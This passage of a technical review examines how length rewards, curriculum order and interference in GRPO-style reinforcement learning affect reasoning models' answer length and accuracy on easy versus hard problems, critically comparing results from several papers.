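| AIME 2025 and 2026 | 60.0% (23,400) | 40.0% (3,713) | 33.3% (2,224) |
| HMMT February 2026 | 39.4% (42,377) | 36.4% (12,967) | 12.1% (7,864) |

After 198 updates, the model had become much better at following instructions, but its answers to the GPQA and AIME questions were five to six times shorter, and its accuracy had dropped by 9 points on GPQA and 20 on AIME. By the end of the stage, its answers were nine times shorter on MMLU and about ten times shorter on AIME, and its accuracy had dropped by 2.6 and 26.7 points, respectively.

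Vollmer attributes the drop to the mix of tasks. Three quarters of the reward came from tasks the model could solve with a checklist of 150 to 400 tokens, and it learned to answer graduate-level science with a checklist too. If Vollmer is right, this is an example of the third link in the original claim, that a preference for short answers carries over from easy tasks to hard ones.

Logos's scores without reasoning also suggest that its reasoning suffered more than its knowledge. When the model answered without reasoning first, its GPQA score fell only from 32.8% before the stage to 31.8% after it. Reasoning first added 19 points to the score before the stage but only 4 points by the end.

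The task mix does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. Science questions were missing from training and mathematics problems made up a quarter of it, yet accuracy fell more on AIME than on GPQA. Pressure for brevity on the mathematics problems themselves could have caused the larger AIME drop, without any influence from the formatting tasks. A comparison model trained on a more balanced mix would help to separate the two explanations, but the developer did not train one. The developer plans to train the next version, Metis-1.7, on a mix with 30% mathematics and 20% science.

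It is also unclear to what extent these tasks are easy problems in the sense used here. They need only short answers, but Vollmer does not report how often Logos solved each kind before training. The evidence also comes from one run of one model, and some of the tests are small. The AIME scores are based on 60 problems, so the fall from 60% to 40% means 12 fewer correct answers. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the model got 17 fewer right after 198 updates and 32 fewer after 264. The decline over the whole stage is too large and too widespread to be chance, but the size of each step is uncertain.

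### How a length reward can penalize correct answers

In the second stage, Vollmer trained separate copies of Logos as specialists and added an explicit length reward. A wrong response got 0. A correct response got 1 if it was no longer than the median correct response in its group, and 0.5 if it was longer. The training algorithm then computed advantages as in GRPO, except that it used the standard deviation of the whole batch.

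Every correct response still gets a higher reward than every wrong one. But Vollmer proves that once more than two thirds of a group is correct, the longer correct responses get a negative advantage, so training makes them less likely.

The proof is short. Let p be the share of responses that are correct and q the share of the correct ones that are short. Let d be the deduction for a long correct response, so that it earns 1 − d. The group's average reward is

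p[q + (1 − q)(1 − d)] = p[1 − d(1 − q)].

A long correct response has a negative advantage if its own reward is below this average. That happens when

p > (1 − d) / [1 − d(1 − q)].

With a deduction of 0.5 and half of the correct responses counted as short, the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. In a group of 16, this means at least 11 correct responses.

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses are correct. The six short correct responses earn 1, the six long correct ones earn 0.5 and the four wrong ones earn 0, so the average is 0.5625. Before division by the standard deviation, their advantages are about +0.44, −0.06 and −0.56, respectively. If only eight are correct, four short and four long, the average is 0.375 and the long correct responses have an advantage of +0.125.

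With this length reward, easy problems directly shorten answers. Under a pure outcome reward, a group in which every response is correct has no effect on the model. Under the length reward, the average of such a group is 0.75, so the eight short responses get +0.25 and the eight long ones get −0.25. A problem that the model has already mastered therefore keeps pushing it towards shorter answers, since the update from such a group depends only on length.

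A smaller deduction raises the threshold, to about 95% if a long correct response loses only 0.1, but cannot remove the problem. When every response in a group is correct, the long ones get below-average rewards however small the deduction is.

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had described the same effect a year earlier, for penalties that grow with length. In its example, three of six responses are correct, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. An existing length penalty reduces their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, while the wrong responses stay at 0. The longest correct response now scores below the average reward of about 0.26, so its advantage changes from +1 to −0.17. A steep enough penalty can therefore make training discourage some correct answers even on problems that are not easy, such as this one, which the model solves only half the time.

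The deeper cause of the short answers is the length reward itself, which scores a long correct answer below the model's current average. Any algorithm that follows the gradient of that reward will, on average, shift probability away from such answers. Both papers instead attribute the problem to how the algorithm compares each response with its group's average, but subtracting an average does not change the expected gradient, as the previous section explained.

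Vollmer reports that the specialist for mathematics and science first improved under this reward and then declined. It started from the model at the end of the first stage. After 40 updates, its GPQA Diamond score had risen from 35.9% to 43.9%, with a median answer length of 1,122 tokens. After 50 updates, it scored 42.4% on HMMT, slightly more than Logos before any reinforcement learning, with answers about a fifth as long. After 78 updates, its scores had fallen to 34.3% on GPQA and 24.2% on HMMT, and its median GPQA answer length had fallen to 676 tokens.

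The developer attributes the decline to negative advantages for valid solutions of roughly 1,200 to 3,000 tokens. The timing fits this explanation only loosely. By the time of the decline, the average share of correct responses per group had passed 56.7% but was still below the two-thirds threshold, and the report does not give the share of groups above it. The scores are also noisy, because the HMMT figures correspond to 33 problems and the fall from 42.4% to 24.2% is a difference of six problems.

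Vollmer's fix takes one line of code. If a correct response has a negative advantage, set the advantage to zero:

A ← max(0, A) for every correct response.

Short correct responses are still rewarded and wrong ones still penalized, while long correct ones have no direct effect. This weakens the pressure for brevity but doesn't end it, because short responses still get +0.25 in a group where every response is correct. As they become more likely, long ones must become less likely. In the previous section's toy model, which has a single probability for answering briefly, the shift toward short responses continues at half the speed with the fix.

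The specialist that declined had finished training before the fix existed, and Vollmer did not retrain it. The developer used the fix only for three other specialists, in runs of 2, 18 and 20 updates. The one trained on knowledge questions for 18 updates rose from 4 to 11 correct answers on HMMT but fell from 20 to 15 on AIME. These runs were too short, and their results too mixed, to show whether the fix prevents the decline.

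### When shorter answers cost little

Li and colleagues test more thoroughly the idea that training should never make correct answers less likely. Their method, decoupled reward policy optimization (DRPO), handles correct and wrong responses separately. It makes all correct responses more likely, with more weight on the short ones, and makes wrong responses less likely without any length reward.

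The weight of a correct response falls exponentially with its length, and the algorithm scales the weights only against those of other correct responses. At the strongest setting tested, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, every 800 extra tokens divide the weight by about 2.7. The three correct responses in the example would get weights of about 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15, so training still reinforces the longest one, but only slightly.

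Researchers trained three models that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using about 40,300 mathematics problems. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DRPO, which includes a length reward, its answers across four benchmarks averaged 1,502 tokens, compared with 3,053 when they used the same method without that reward. Its accuracy was 2.6% lower. An earlier method, which penalizes correct answers longer than average, shortened answers by 38% and lowered accuracy by 7.1%.

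On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 1,563 tokens to 356, while accuracy fell by 1.1%. Accuracy fell more on harder benchmarks, and most on AIME. The measured losses may be too low for the hardest problems, because Li and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,000 tokens in both training and testing, so the comparison models could not benefit from very long reasoning either.

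How much answers shrink is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. DRPO cut the length of answers on GSM8K by 77% with almost no loss of accuracy, and Logos lost little on MMLU when its answers became nine times shorter. On AIME competition problems, the model that Wu and colleagues trained became more accurate even as its answers shrank by two thirds. All of these models had started out writing far more than they needed to on many problems. Training does harm when it also removes steps that the model needs to reach the answer, which happens more readily on hard problems because they need more steps.

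The tasks rewarded in training also seem to matter. Logos gave answers of similar length at two points in its training. After the first stage, which consisted mostly of formatting and tool calls, it scored 35.9% on GPQA Diamond with a median of 978 tokens. After forty more updates, on mathematics and science, it scored 43.9% with a median of 1,122 tokens. The small difference in length is unlikely to explain the eight-point gain. The model had probably learned to make better use of a short answer once its reward depended on solving problems of this kind. However, its AIME score was still only 31.7%, compared with 60.0% before reinforcement learning.

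The image and audio examples fit the same pattern, although the plain GRPO runs did not reward brevity. The model that answered 1 to the question about 56 boxes needed only one more short sentence, reading off the row for 5, and it had not run out of room.

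## Does the order of easy and hard problems change what is learned?

A model that trains on easy problems first could settle into short answers before it meets a problem that needs a long one. If so, the order of the training problems should affect what the model learns, even with the same mix of problems. In the paper that makes the original claim, Parashar and colleagues compared several orders and found large differences in some runs. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on arithmetic and logic problems in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* and found almost no difference.

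### Four training schedules

Parashar and colleagues call their method E2H Reasoner, for "easy to hard". Their three main datasets were Blocksworld, Countdown and MATH. They trained on four difficulty levels of each and kept a fifth, harder level for testing. Countdown games had two to five numbers to combine in training and six in testing. For MATH, a collection of high-school mathematics problems, they used the dataset's own difficulty labels, which run from 1 to 5. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. Each run lasted up to 1,600 GRPO updates.

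A schedule sets the probability that the next training problem comes from each level. Let the K levels run from k = 0, the easiest, to k = K − 1, the hardest, and let t be the current update out of T. The researchers compared four schedules:

- **Balanced:** every level has probability 1/K throughout. This is what happens by default when difficulty plays no part in the sampling.
- **Sequential:** training goes through the levels one at a time, so the current level has probability 1 and the others 0.
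- **Cosine:** level k has weight α(K − 1 − k) + (1 − α)k, where α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)) falls from 1 to 0 during training.
- **Gaussian:** level k has weight exp(−(x − k)²/2σ²), where x = (t/T)^β × (K − 1).

For the last two, dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probability.

With four levels, the cosine schedule starts with 50% of problems from the easiest level, 33% and 17% from the next two, and none from the hardest. Halfway through, the shares are equal, and by the end they are the reverse of the starting shares, with 50% from the hardest level and none from the easiest.

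The Gaussian schedule samples mostly from levels near a centre x, which moves from the easiest level to the hardest during training. σ controls how widely the samples spread around x, and a smaller β moves x past the easy levels sooner. If σ and β are both 0.5, then a quarter of the way through training x = √0.25 × 3 = 1.5, halfway between the second and third levels. Those two levels are each 0.5 from the centre and have a weight of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The easiest and hardest levels are each 1.5 away and have a weight of exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. The four levels therefore get about 1%, 49%, 49% and 1% of the samples. At the same point in the cosine schedule, 43% of samples come from the easiest level and 7% from the hardest.

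### The same puzzles in a different order

The table gives Qwen 1.5B's percentage accuracy on Blocksworld puzzles by number of steps. Training included no eight-step puzzles.

| Schedule | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Balanced | 98.0 | 100 | 84.5 | 26.3 | 5.3 |
| Sequential | 46.0 | 100 | 45.2 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
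| Cosine | 100 | 100 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 98.0 | 100 | 95.3 | 32.9 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 34.5 | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 17.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The comparison between the balanced and cosine schedules is the most informative because both used 3,200 samples from each level. The cosine schedule's totals are equal because its four weights always add up to 6 and α averages 0.5 over the run, so each level's weight averages 1.5. The model solved about 84% of four-step puzzles after balanced training but 15.5% after cosine training. On six-step puzzles, it solved 26.3% after balanced training (21.1% in another of the paper's tables) and none after cosine training. The amount of easy data cannot explain these differences, so order mattered here.

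The model could solve more of the six-step puzzles than it did under any of these schedules. After supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate example solutions, it solved 55.3% of them.

The amount of easy data does not explain the Gaussian results either. By the formula, one-step puzzles make up roughly 2%, 5% and 9% of training under the three settings, in the order of the table. All three shares are below the balanced schedule's 25%, but only the first setting beat that schedule. Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three settings for each dataset in their main results, which makes the Gaussian schedule look somewhat better than it is.

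The sequential schedule starts with a stage of only one-step puzzles, yet it led the model to solve almost three times as many four-step puzzles as cosine training did. This result also doesn't fit a simple rule that easy problems do harm when they come first, since under that rule the sequential schedule should have done the most damage. The model's weakness was on one-step puzzles, where it scored only 46%, presumably because it had forgotten some of what it learned in the first stage.

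The learning rate, which scales the size of every update, may account for part of the difference. Parashar and colleagues lowered it during training along a cosine curve. If it fell to zero by the end, as is usual, it was proportional to α, and late samples changed the model less than early ones. If each sample is weighted by the learning rate at the time, six-step puzzles make up 25% of training under the balanced schedule, 12.5% under the cosine schedule, and about 2.5% under a sequential schedule with four equal stages. A model that meets hard problems late would therefore learn less from them even if it had picked up no bad habits. However, four-step puzzles still make up about 21% of the weighted training under the cosine schedule, which seems too small a reduction to explain a drop from 84% to 15.5%.

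Chance differences between runs may also contribute, since the tables give a single figure for each schedule, with no error ranges.

### A model that solved only one-step puzzles

The results for LLaMA 3B fit the claim about short answers best. Before training, it solved some one-step puzzles but no two-step ones. After balanced training, it solved all the one- and two-step puzzles, 94.1% of the four-step ones and 38.9% of the six-step ones. After sequential or cosine training, it solved all the one-step puzzles but none of the longer ones.

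A model that had learned to answer every puzzle with one well-chosen action would get exactly these scores. It would also have trouble recovering, because if every rollout for a two-step puzzle contains a single action, every rollout fails and GRPO provides no training signal for adding a second. This seems to have happened in the sequential run. The model still solved every one-step puzzle at the end, even though the later stages contained none, which suggests that those stages hardly changed it.

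But the scores do not prove that the model gave one-step answers. It would also score 0% on two-step puzzles if it wrote two actions and always got at least one wrong. Early training could have reduced the variety of its answers so much that it never found a correct longer plan, whatever plan length it preferred. Short plans also don't show that the model's reasoning was short, because a model can write a page of reasoning before giving the single action that solves a one-step puzzle.

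Parashar and colleagues assert the mechanism without measuring it. They don't report response lengths or analyze shortcut use. Even counting the actions in the failed plans would have helped.

The zeros for LLaMA 3B under the cosine schedule come from the paper's main results table. An appendix table instead gives 100% on two-step puzzles and 15.5% on four-step ones. This is almost certainly a copying error, because all 15 figures in that row, across Blocksworld, Countdown and MATH, are identical to those for Qwen 1.5B.

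### Habits from the training mix

Some other runs suggest that models pick up habits about solution length, and that these can favor either shorter or longer solutions. After Parashar and colleagues trained Qwen 1.5B on two-, four- and six-step puzzles, it solved 55.5% of the two-step puzzles and none of the one-step ones. After training only on six-step puzzles, Qwen 3B solved 72.4% of those and 86.9% of the four-step puzzles, but only 42.2% of the two-step and 50% of the one-step puzzles. On Countdown, Qwen 1.5B solved 16% of the two-number games before training and none after training only on five-number games.

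A natural explanation is that these models had learned to write long solutions and kept doing so when a short one was correct, though this is again an inference from accuracy alone. If it is right, models learn how long to write from the range of lengths in the training set, and learning short solutions from easy problems is just one example.

The same runs show how much the value of easy problems depends on the model. Qwen 1.5B needed easy puzzles to learn Blocksworld. After training on six-step puzzles alone, it scored 0% at every length, and adding four-step puzzles helped it solve only 2% of one-step puzzles. After training on all four levels, it solved most puzzles of up to four steps.

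Qwen 3B scored highest on six-step puzzles, 72.4%, when it trained only on them. The best Gaussian schedule reached 53.3%, and the balanced schedule about 38%. Before training, Qwen 3B solved about 1% of the six-step puzzles, which may have been enough for an occasional reward. Training only on six-step puzzles also gave it four times as many of them as a balanced run of the same length, so the amount of hard data, unlike the amount of easy data, may have mattered a good deal here. But when the same model trained only on eight-step puzzles, it solved none of the six- or eight-step ones.

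### Where the pattern breaks down

Qwen 3B did better with the cosine schedule than with balanced training, solving 94.1% of four-step puzzles rather than 88.1%, and 52.0% of six-step puzzles rather than about 38%. The sequential schedule was also slightly better than balanced training on six-step puzzles, at 42.1%, but worse on four-step ones.

The models' initial abilities may explain this. Before training, Qwen 3B solved about 7% of the two-step puzzles and about 7% of the four-step puzzles, so it could earn some reward on both from the start. Qwen 1.5B and LLaMA 3B solved no two-step puzzles, so they depended on one-step puzzles for their first rewards. They would therefore be hurt more if training on one-step puzzles narrowed the range of their answers.

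The other datasets do not follow the Blocksworld pattern consistently. On Countdown games with four numbers, Qwen 1.5B scored 28.8% after balanced training and 25.9% after cosine training. It scored 57.2% with the sequential schedule, which had done worse than the balanced one on Blocksworld, and 70.4% with the best Gaussian schedule. LLaMA 3B scored 71.6% after balanced training and zero after cosine training.

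*Curriculum Learning with Success-Rate-Driven Adaptive Gaussian Scheduler*, a student project by Lee at Stanford University, also found that an easy-to-hard curriculum beat random sampling on Countdown. Lee's explanation is that exposure to hard problems is a major cause of better reasoning performance. This fits the finding that schedules that move on from easy games do well on Countdown, but it is weak support for any particular order, since a schedule can include more hard problems without starting from easy ones.

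On MATH, the choice of schedule made little difference to Qwen 1.5B, whose accuracy on level 4 problems stayed between 46.3% and 48.7%. The cosine schedule raised LLaMA 3B's level 4 accuracy to 34.3%, from 22.0% with balanced training, although the same model did far worse with the cosine schedule than with balanced training on Blocksworld and Countdown.

The gains on MATH also carried over to OlympiadBench, a benchmark of harder competition problems. Qwen 1.5B had a pass@32 there of 33.3% after balanced training on MATH, 39.3% after Gaussian training and 40.0% after cosine training. Emphasizing easy problems early in training evidently did not stop the model from learning to solve harder ones.

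Parashar and colleagues suggest that the cosine schedule suits tasks where the model starts with reasonable success at every difficulty level, as on MATH, and that the Gaussian schedule is safer when hard problems rarely earn reward. This is plausible, but the number of difficulty levels can matter as much as the schedule. On GSM8K, the cosine schedule gave an average accuracy of 75.7% with four levels and 79.1% with three, while balanced training gave 77.1%.

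The algorithm made an even larger difference. The researchers repeated some runs with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves out problems on which every rollout gets the same reward. Under the cosine schedule, Qwen 1.5B scored 96.4% on four-step Blocksworld puzzles with DAPO, compared with 15.5% with GRPO. With DAPO, it also scored 89.3% under the balanced schedule and 98.8% under the Gaussian schedule. This model can therefore start with easy puzzles and still do well on longer ones.

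In their slides for the ICLR machine-learning conference, Parashar and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary because the schedule steers DAPO towards problems that the model can learn from but has not yet mastered. Combining them also reduced the share of training batches in which every advantage was zero. But the published version of DAPO also, among other changes, allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens and averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, which removes length normalization. The runs do not show which change made the cosine schedule work.

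### What the sample-size proof covers

Parashar and colleagues also offer a proof that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hardest level. The proof assumes that each stage needs a fixed fraction of the samples that the next stage needs. In their three-level example, this fraction is 1/1.96, so the whole curriculum needs 1 + 1/1.96 + 1/1.96², or about 1.77, times as many samples as its final stage. They suggest that direct training needs 1.8 times as many samples as that stage, which is slightly more than the curriculum needs.

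The result depends on an assumed value of m. With four levels, as in the experiments, the same calculation gives a cost of about 1.90, so the curriculum would do worse at m = 1.8. The proof also compares a curriculum only with training on the hardest level. It therefore supports including easier problems but does not show that they should come first, since a balanced schedule also includes them.

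### A comparison that also measured length

Mordig and colleagues tested order more systematically, using three sets of artificial problems whose difficulty they could control exactly.

The first set consists of multi-step arithmetic problems. In a two-step example, Joshua owns 15 metres of rope, receives 14 more, and then has 5 metres more than Alex, so Alex must have 24. In the second set, the model only has to add up what everyone owns. The third consists of logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which people are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

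They trained the models on easier problems and tested them on harder ones as well. The chains had one to five steps in training and up to 18 in testing, the sums had two to ten quantities in training and up to 19 in testing, and the logic puzzles had three to six characters in training and up to ten in testing. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters.

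The experiments used five training schedules with the same number of updates. One drew problems at random from all difficulty levels. Two went through the levels one at a time, either from easy to hard or from hard to easy. The last two started with the easiest or the hardest level and gradually added the others. None of the other four schedules consistently beat random sampling, either with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning.

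The table compares random sampling with the easy-to-hard schedule that went through one level at a time. It gives accuracy, in per cent, on chains of 11 to 18 steps, more than twice as long as any in training:

| Model | No training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69 | 75 | 76 |

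Training raised every model's accuracy, by up to 43 points, but the order of the problems changed it by at most two points. Differences at a single level of difficulty were sometimes larger. For example, Qwen3 0.6B solved 74% of the sums with 12 quantities after random sampling and 82% after easy-to-hard training. With 128 test problems per level, this gap could easily be due to chance.

These schedules also varied the amount of easy data, though Mordig and colleagues present the experiment as a test of order. Under their sampling rules, one-step chains made up about 7% of training when it started with the hardest level and added easier ones, 20% with random sampling, and 41% when it started with the easiest level and added harder ones. On these problems, neither the order nor a sixfold difference in the amount of the easiest data had a consistent effect.

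Mordig and colleagues also measured response length, which Parashar and his co-authors did not. Models generally wrote more on harder problems, and the distribution of lengths was very similar under all the schedules. The hard-to-easy schedule is the most relevant to the claim about short answers, because the last third of its training consisted entirely of one-step chains. If training on easy problems strongly shortened responses, they should have been shorter under this schedule. Mordig and colleagues suggest that order may not have affected accuracy because it did not change how much the models reasoned.

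### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well the models could solve the problems before training. Llama 3.2 1B already solved 95% of the one-step chains, 73% of the two-step ones and 39% of the five-step ones, so it could earn reward at every training level from the first update, whatever the order. It also had little left to learn from one-step chains, so a long run of them would hardly have changed it. On Blocksworld, Qwen 1.5B and LLaMA 3B had to learn even the one-step puzzles almost from scratch, so the updates from those puzzles were large.

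Guessing also yields less reward in arithmetic than on one-step Blocksworld puzzles. The model could learn from easy arithmetic problems to add up every number in the text, but this surface pattern works at every difficulty level, so it is not a shortcut.

The knights-and-knaves puzzles are a better test in this respect. With three characters there are eight possible answers, so a random guess is right one time in eight, compared with one time in 1,024 with ten characters. The order of the problems made no consistent difference on these puzzles. But Mordig and colleagues trained on them for only about 40 batches of 256 problems, by their stated settings, and the training improved accuracy less than it did on the arithmetic chains. They also put a worked example in the prompt, which may have discouraged guessing.

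Batch size may matter too. With 256 problems in every batch, a few lucky or unlucky rollouts have little influence on an update. Parashar and colleagues' figures imply only eight samples per update, so chance had more influence on their models early in training, when a habit could take hold.

Mordig and colleagues acknowledge limits to their negative result. They fixed the number of updates and compared the models at the end, so they could have missed an order that only speeds up learning. They also tested only artificial problems and fixed schedules, not schedules that adjust the difficulty as the model improves.

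## How can progress on easy problems stop progress on hard ones?

When Parashar and colleagues trained LLaMA 3B on Blocksworld one level at a time, it learned the one-step puzzles and then made no progress on longer ones. Three mechanisms could explain this, and all of them lead to the same low scores on hard problems. The model may have picked up a habit of giving short answers. It may never have earned a reward on the longer puzzles, so it had nothing to learn from. Or the cause may be interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another, whether or not it changes the length of the answers.

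### A preference that removes its own correction

The earlier toy model, in which a single probability s of answering briefly applies to every problem, shows how a language model can keep giving short answers after training starts to favour long ones. Suppose easy problems have pushed s to 0.99, and training then switches entirely to hard problems, where short answers succeed 2% of the time and long ones 30%. The gradient now favours long answers, but its size is proportional to s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 when s is 0.5 and 0.0099 when s is 0.99, so the update to θ, the parameter that determines s, is about 25 times smaller at 0.99. GRPO's division by the standard deviation barely helps, since the update still shrinks about 22-fold with groups of eight.

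The update is small because the model rarely gives a long answer. When s is 0.5, a rollout on a hard problem has a 15% chance of being both long and correct, and a group of eight has about a 73% chance of containing at least one such rollout. When s is 0.99, these chances fall to 0.3% and about 2%. Correct short answers then outnumber correct long ones by more than six to one, even though a long answer is 15 times as likely to be correct.

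The stronger the habit, the more updates it takes to reverse. If every update followed the exact gradient, moving s from 0.99 to 0.1 would take about nine times as many updates as moving it from 0.5 to 0.1. Starting from 0.999, it would take about 77 times as many.

But the same factor also slows the formation of the habit. With the ten-point advantage for short answers assumed earlier, raising s from 0.5 to 0.99 on easy problems takes, on average, about 2.8 times as many updates as bringing it back to 0.5 on hard ones. A lasting block on harder reasoning therefore requires another cause, such as a learning rate that has already fallen by the time training reaches the hard problems, or too few hard problems to outweigh the easy ones.

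Real models can reach this region. In the run by Fang and colleagues that collapsed into the short mode, fewer than ten of 1,024 responses were still long, so s had passed 0.99. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports a looser parallel, involving different domains rather than easy and hard versions of the same task. Models were trained on mathematics and then chat, or in the reverse order. Besides forgetting some of the first domain, they could become less able to learn the second, which the paper calls rigidity. The paper links rigidity to entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, which usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training.

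### Hard problems that earn no reward

In GRPO, when all eight answers in a group are wrong, each gets an advantage of zero, so the problem has no effect on the model. This happens with or without easy problems in the training data. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of its groups contain no correct answer. That figure is 92% at a solve rate of 1%, and 98% at 0.2%.

In *Cog-DRIFT* (2026), training a model with GRPO on problems it had failed 64 times out of 64 brought little or no improvement. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found much the same in physics, after training Qwen3-8B on 190 problems. The model rarely learned to solve the kinds of problem it had never solved in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and neither more training nor a different reward changed this. When the researchers changed the numbers in the few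 it did learn to solve, only about half of the previously correct solutions still gave the right answer.

A simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) isolates the effect more cleanly. Its easy problems contain only easy decisions, while each hard problem contains four difficult ones. After three passes through the data, GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on the easy problems and 0.0% on the hard ones. The researchers then gave the model hints and kept the hinted responses that a checker accepted. They kept an average of only 7.4 responses per run, but accuracy on hard problems rose to 99.5% because the same difficult decisions recurred across problems. Evidently, the original model could already learn the hard problems and needed only a first success to learn from.

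A model that fails a problem many times in a row may still have a small chance of solving it. Qu and colleagues put a problem in their hard set only after the model had failed it 128 times, yet when they tested the untrained model again, it solved these problems 0.57% of the time. A model with exactly that success rate on a problem would fail all 128 attempts about 48% of the time. Training on the hard set alone raised the rate to 13.6%, so an occasional lucky success was enough to start learning on some of the problems.

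Eight failures produce zero gradient when the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's own average. If a wrong answer earns −1 and the algorithm instead compares it with a running average over many problems, eight failures still push the model away from all eight answers. The model then learns to avoid those answers, but not how to solve the problem.

### Interference between problems

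Several years before developers trained language models this way, *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) described a way that success on one task can hold back progress on another. The name comes from a plot of learning paths that looks a little like a ray (the fish).

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is correct in situation 1, and action 2 in situation 2. The policy has a separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that makes action 1 more likely in both. Raising the shared parameter therefore helps in situation 1 and hurts in situation 2. Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). Under exact gradient updates, the success rates change at the speeds

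dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab and dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab.

The squared terms are each situation's contribution to its own progress, and −ab is the harm each does to the other. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time in situation 1 and 30% in situation 2. Then a is 0.0475 and b is 0.21, so J₂ rises at a rate of 0.078 while J₁ falls at 0.005. Performance in the harder situation falls whenever b is more than twice a. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region.

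Once the policy has mastered situation 2, b is close to zero and the harm stops. But J₁ may be very small by then, and the rate at which it improves depends on a². At a success rate of 1%, it improves about 640 times more slowly than at 50%. The average score therefore rises, stays almost flat for a long time, and then rises again. With eight situations, the researchers saw a series of these plateaus, each much longer than the one before.

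Plateaus occur only when two conditions hold together. The situations must pull shared parameters in different directions, and the policy must learn from its own attempts, so it has little to learn from when it performs poorly. Supervised learning removes the second condition by giving the policy the correct action. The factor J(1 − J) then becomes 1 − J, which is largest where the policy fails most, and the plateaus disappear even though the situations still interfere. Schaul and colleagues caution that learning one task can also help with another, and that many reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus.

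The toy model of short answers describes one case of interference, where easy and hard problems pull the shared parameter θ in opposite directions. In a real model, problems share billions of parameters and can interfere in other ways. For example, training on easy problems can make the model prefer an algebraic technique that hinders it on hard problems, without changing the length of its answers.

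Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a formula for this in language models. Suppose an update uses answer y to problem x. For a small learning rate η, the log-probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′ changes by approximately

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × K × A.

Here A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the model's parameters. If y is correct, y′ becomes more likely too when K is positive, but less likely when K is negative, even if y′ is the correct answer to x′.

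Suppose, only for illustration, that the learning rate is one millionth, the advantage is 0.38 and K is −100,000. One update then lowers the log-probability of y′ by 0.038, making y′ about 4% less likely. After a hundred such updates, the probability of y′ is about 2% of its original value. If x′ is a hard problem whose groups contain no successes, its own rollouts do nothing to reverse the decline.

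Nguyen and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems, for 500 updates with eight rollouts per problem. Averaged over four benchmarks, pass@1 rose steadily, but pass@256 fell below that of the original model after about 300 updates and kept falling. Correct solutions that the original model wrote also became less likely during training, and this decline correlated with the loss of pass@k.

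Some of the decline in that last measurement may reflect less variety in the model's solutions to each problem, rather than interference between problems. The probabilities of all possible answers to a problem add up to one, so if a model settles on one correct solution, other correct solutions to the same problem must become less likely. The fall in pass@256 is better evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems, at least within 256 attempts.

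The same paper analyses this loss of variety. When two answers are equally correct, the one that is already more likely gains more from training. Short answers can therefore spread without higher accuracy or extra weight if they are already more common, which qualifies the earlier conclusion that they need one or the other. By the same logic, a model that usually writes long answers would come to write them even more often.

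One of the paper's examples closely resembles a learned shortcut, although it concerns the type of reasoning rather than its length. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems, and the models almost entirely stopped using code during training. The preference for words carried over to Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative science problems, where code had been more accurate at the start.

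Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it picks the most likely token at every step. (The printed formula has this condition the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.) SELF also adds a penalty for making the original model's answers unlikely. On Minerva, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | None | 16.8 | 70.7 |
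| | GRPO | 24.0 | 65.1 |
| | SELF | 23.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| | GRPO | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| | SELF | 30.4 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 8.3 | 49.3 |
| | GRPO | 15.8 | 50.7 |
| | SELF | 17.0 | 57.4 |

SELF kept nearly all of the gain in pass@1, or improved on it, and had a higher pass@256 than GRPO for every model. This fits the idea that training on problems the model already solves hurts pass@256. But SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so the comparison does not show how much each contributes.

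### Training on easy and hard problems together

Qu and colleagues tested the effect of easy problems more directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, either alone or with 256 easier ones that the model solved about 30% of the time. With the easier problems included, the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts rose faster at first, but levelled off below the share reached by training on hard problems alone. When the model solved the added problems about 60% of the time, it learned to solve even fewer of the hard ones.

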